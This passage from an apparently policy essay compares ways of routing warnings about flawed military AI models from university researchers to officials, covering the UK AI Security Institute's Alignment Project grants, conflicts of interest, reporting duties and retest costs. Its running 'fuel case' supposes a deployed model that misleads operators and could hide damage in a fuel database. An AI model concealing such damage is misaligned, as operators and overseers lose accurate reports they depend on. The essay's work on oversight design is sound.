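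The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant program for outside researchers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and then chose 60. One group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of training more predictable.

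The project has £27 million, an average of £450,000 per winner if the first round used all of it. That is less than half the $1.5 million cap on AI Forge's first projects, but AISI accepted applicants from around the world and spread the money over many more ideas. ARIA is one of the funders, so Britain already has a DARPA-style agency supporting research that a standing adviser manages.

If the team in the fuel case had one of these grants, and the British military used the model, AISI, as the funder, would learn of the flaw. Its own testers could repeat the experiment, and it could offer the team another grant after month twelve. AISI also has access to the top of government. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on November 29 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and his office published the letter the next day. AISI's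 vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Those links depend heavily on the people involved. Transformer notes that AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it couldn't order the military to stop using the model. It isn't guaranteed access to new models either. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on September 7 that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

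Combining research and advice in one body creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. A grantee who found a flaw in one of these companies' models would be criticizing a sponsor's product. AISI's public money gives it some protection. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports another £120 million for it in the October budget. But even without corporate money, AISI would be judging its own investment if it paid for a new monitoring tool and then advised ministers to rely on it.

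AISI seems to have had more effect than its US counterpart, CAISI. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. That doesn't prove that one body should do all three jobs, because AISI also has six to nine times as much money, depending on whether one counts a loan to CAISI, and Britain's system of government is different.

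The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes what might be an American equivalent. The Commerce Department would sponsor a new federally funded research center to advance AI science and identify security risks. Such a center couldn't take part in a Project Venture under AI Forge's current rules.

The table assumes a well-designed version of each arrangement, so the last two columns describe something better than today's CAISSI or AISI.

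| | DARPA alone | Panel inside DARPA | DARPA and a separate body | Standing body that funds research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the flaw? | The manager, then the council | The manager and the panel | The manager and the body, at the same time | The body, directly from its grantee |
| Who must act? | Nobody | DARPA's director must consider the panel's advice | A named official must reply | A named official must reply |
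| Who can publish? | The university | The university, and the panel if DARPA agrees | The university on the general flaw, the body on unclassified results | The same |
| What remains after month twelve? | A paper and code | Those and a file | An open case and regular retests | An open case, regular retests and perhaps a new grant |

The combined body has fewer handovers where a warning can get lost. If a warning has to pass through three offices and each passes it on 90 percent of the time, it arrives 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two offices. But pairing DARPA with a separate adviser brings in a second set of experts who didn't choose or fund the research, and it keeps the freedom to drop a bad idea, as ARIA can. It is also the smaller change for the Defense Department, which already has AI Forge. A combined body would need a new research budget or would have to take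 over DARPA's.

### What a working link needs

The fuel case shows where a pairing could break down. The first gap is between the public model and the Army's. Cleared staff have to bridge it, because the university team may include foreign students and people who don't want a clearance. These staff need to know enough about machine learning to repeat the experiment themselves rather than just relay messages.

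They also need access to the deployed system, including its instructions, version history and records of tool failures. With that access, they could replace the guess of "three a day or two a week" with a count.

A duty to report should have a clear trigger, or the office will get too many reports of minor faults. A reasonable trigger would be a repeatable flaw, in a model the department uses, that could mislead an operator about something important. The team could have seven days to report the flaw, and should send the report to both the standing body and the program manager so that neither can quietly ignore it.

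The named recipient should be the official responsible for the Army's system, with a copy to the deputy secretary of defense. The recipient could have 30 days to state in writing whether the Army will fix the model, restrict its use or accept the risk, and why. The Army could still carry on as before, but there would be a signed decision that an investigator could find after an accident.

Finally, funding has to continue after the program ends. Suppose the body has 20 open cases, each model gets six updates a year, and each retest takes one person two weeks. That is 240 weeks of work a year, or about five full-time staff. At $300,000 each, including overhead, they would cost $1.5 million a year, the same as one Project Venture at the first-cycle cap. The larger difficulty is that DARPA's budget is for research and prototypes, so the department would probably have to pay for this work from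 another account.

### What the link would cost

Research would slow down, since a team that spends two weeks preparing a report that outsiders can reproduce loses about 4 percent of its year. Delaying publication could slow it more. Some delay is justified because an enemy who knew about the flaw could attack the fuel database and expect the model to hide some of the damage. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A similar limit would let the team publish in month eight. If officials could extend the delay as often as they liked, the paper might never appear.

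Secrecy might also keep the university researchers from learning whether their finding held up in the field, because the rate at which an Army database fails is probably sensitive and the cleared staff might be unable to share it. The researchers would want this feedback most, since it would show whether their laboratory test predicts anything. The standing body could help by releasing a short unclassified answer, such as "confirmed, but less frequent", and by keeping the experiment on the public model open.

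The hardest drawback to control is the pressure on program managers. They need military partners to adopt their results, and a manager whose team embarrasses the Army may lose the program's best customer. Managers could avoid the problem by studying older models or choosing topics unlikely to involve a fielded system.

A duty to report could make this worse. Suppose that without the duty, AI Forge teams would find ten serious flaws a year, and warnings about three would reach the people using the models. With the duty, all the warnings would reach them, but managers might become cautious and the teams might find fewer flaws. Users would still hear about more flaws than before if the teams found five, but fewer if they found only two.

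DARPA could counter this by treating a confirmed flaw as a success when it reviews a program, and the standing body could choose some of the models that teams test. Neither step would help much if a manager hopes to work next for the company that built the model, which is another reason to let university teams report flaws directly.
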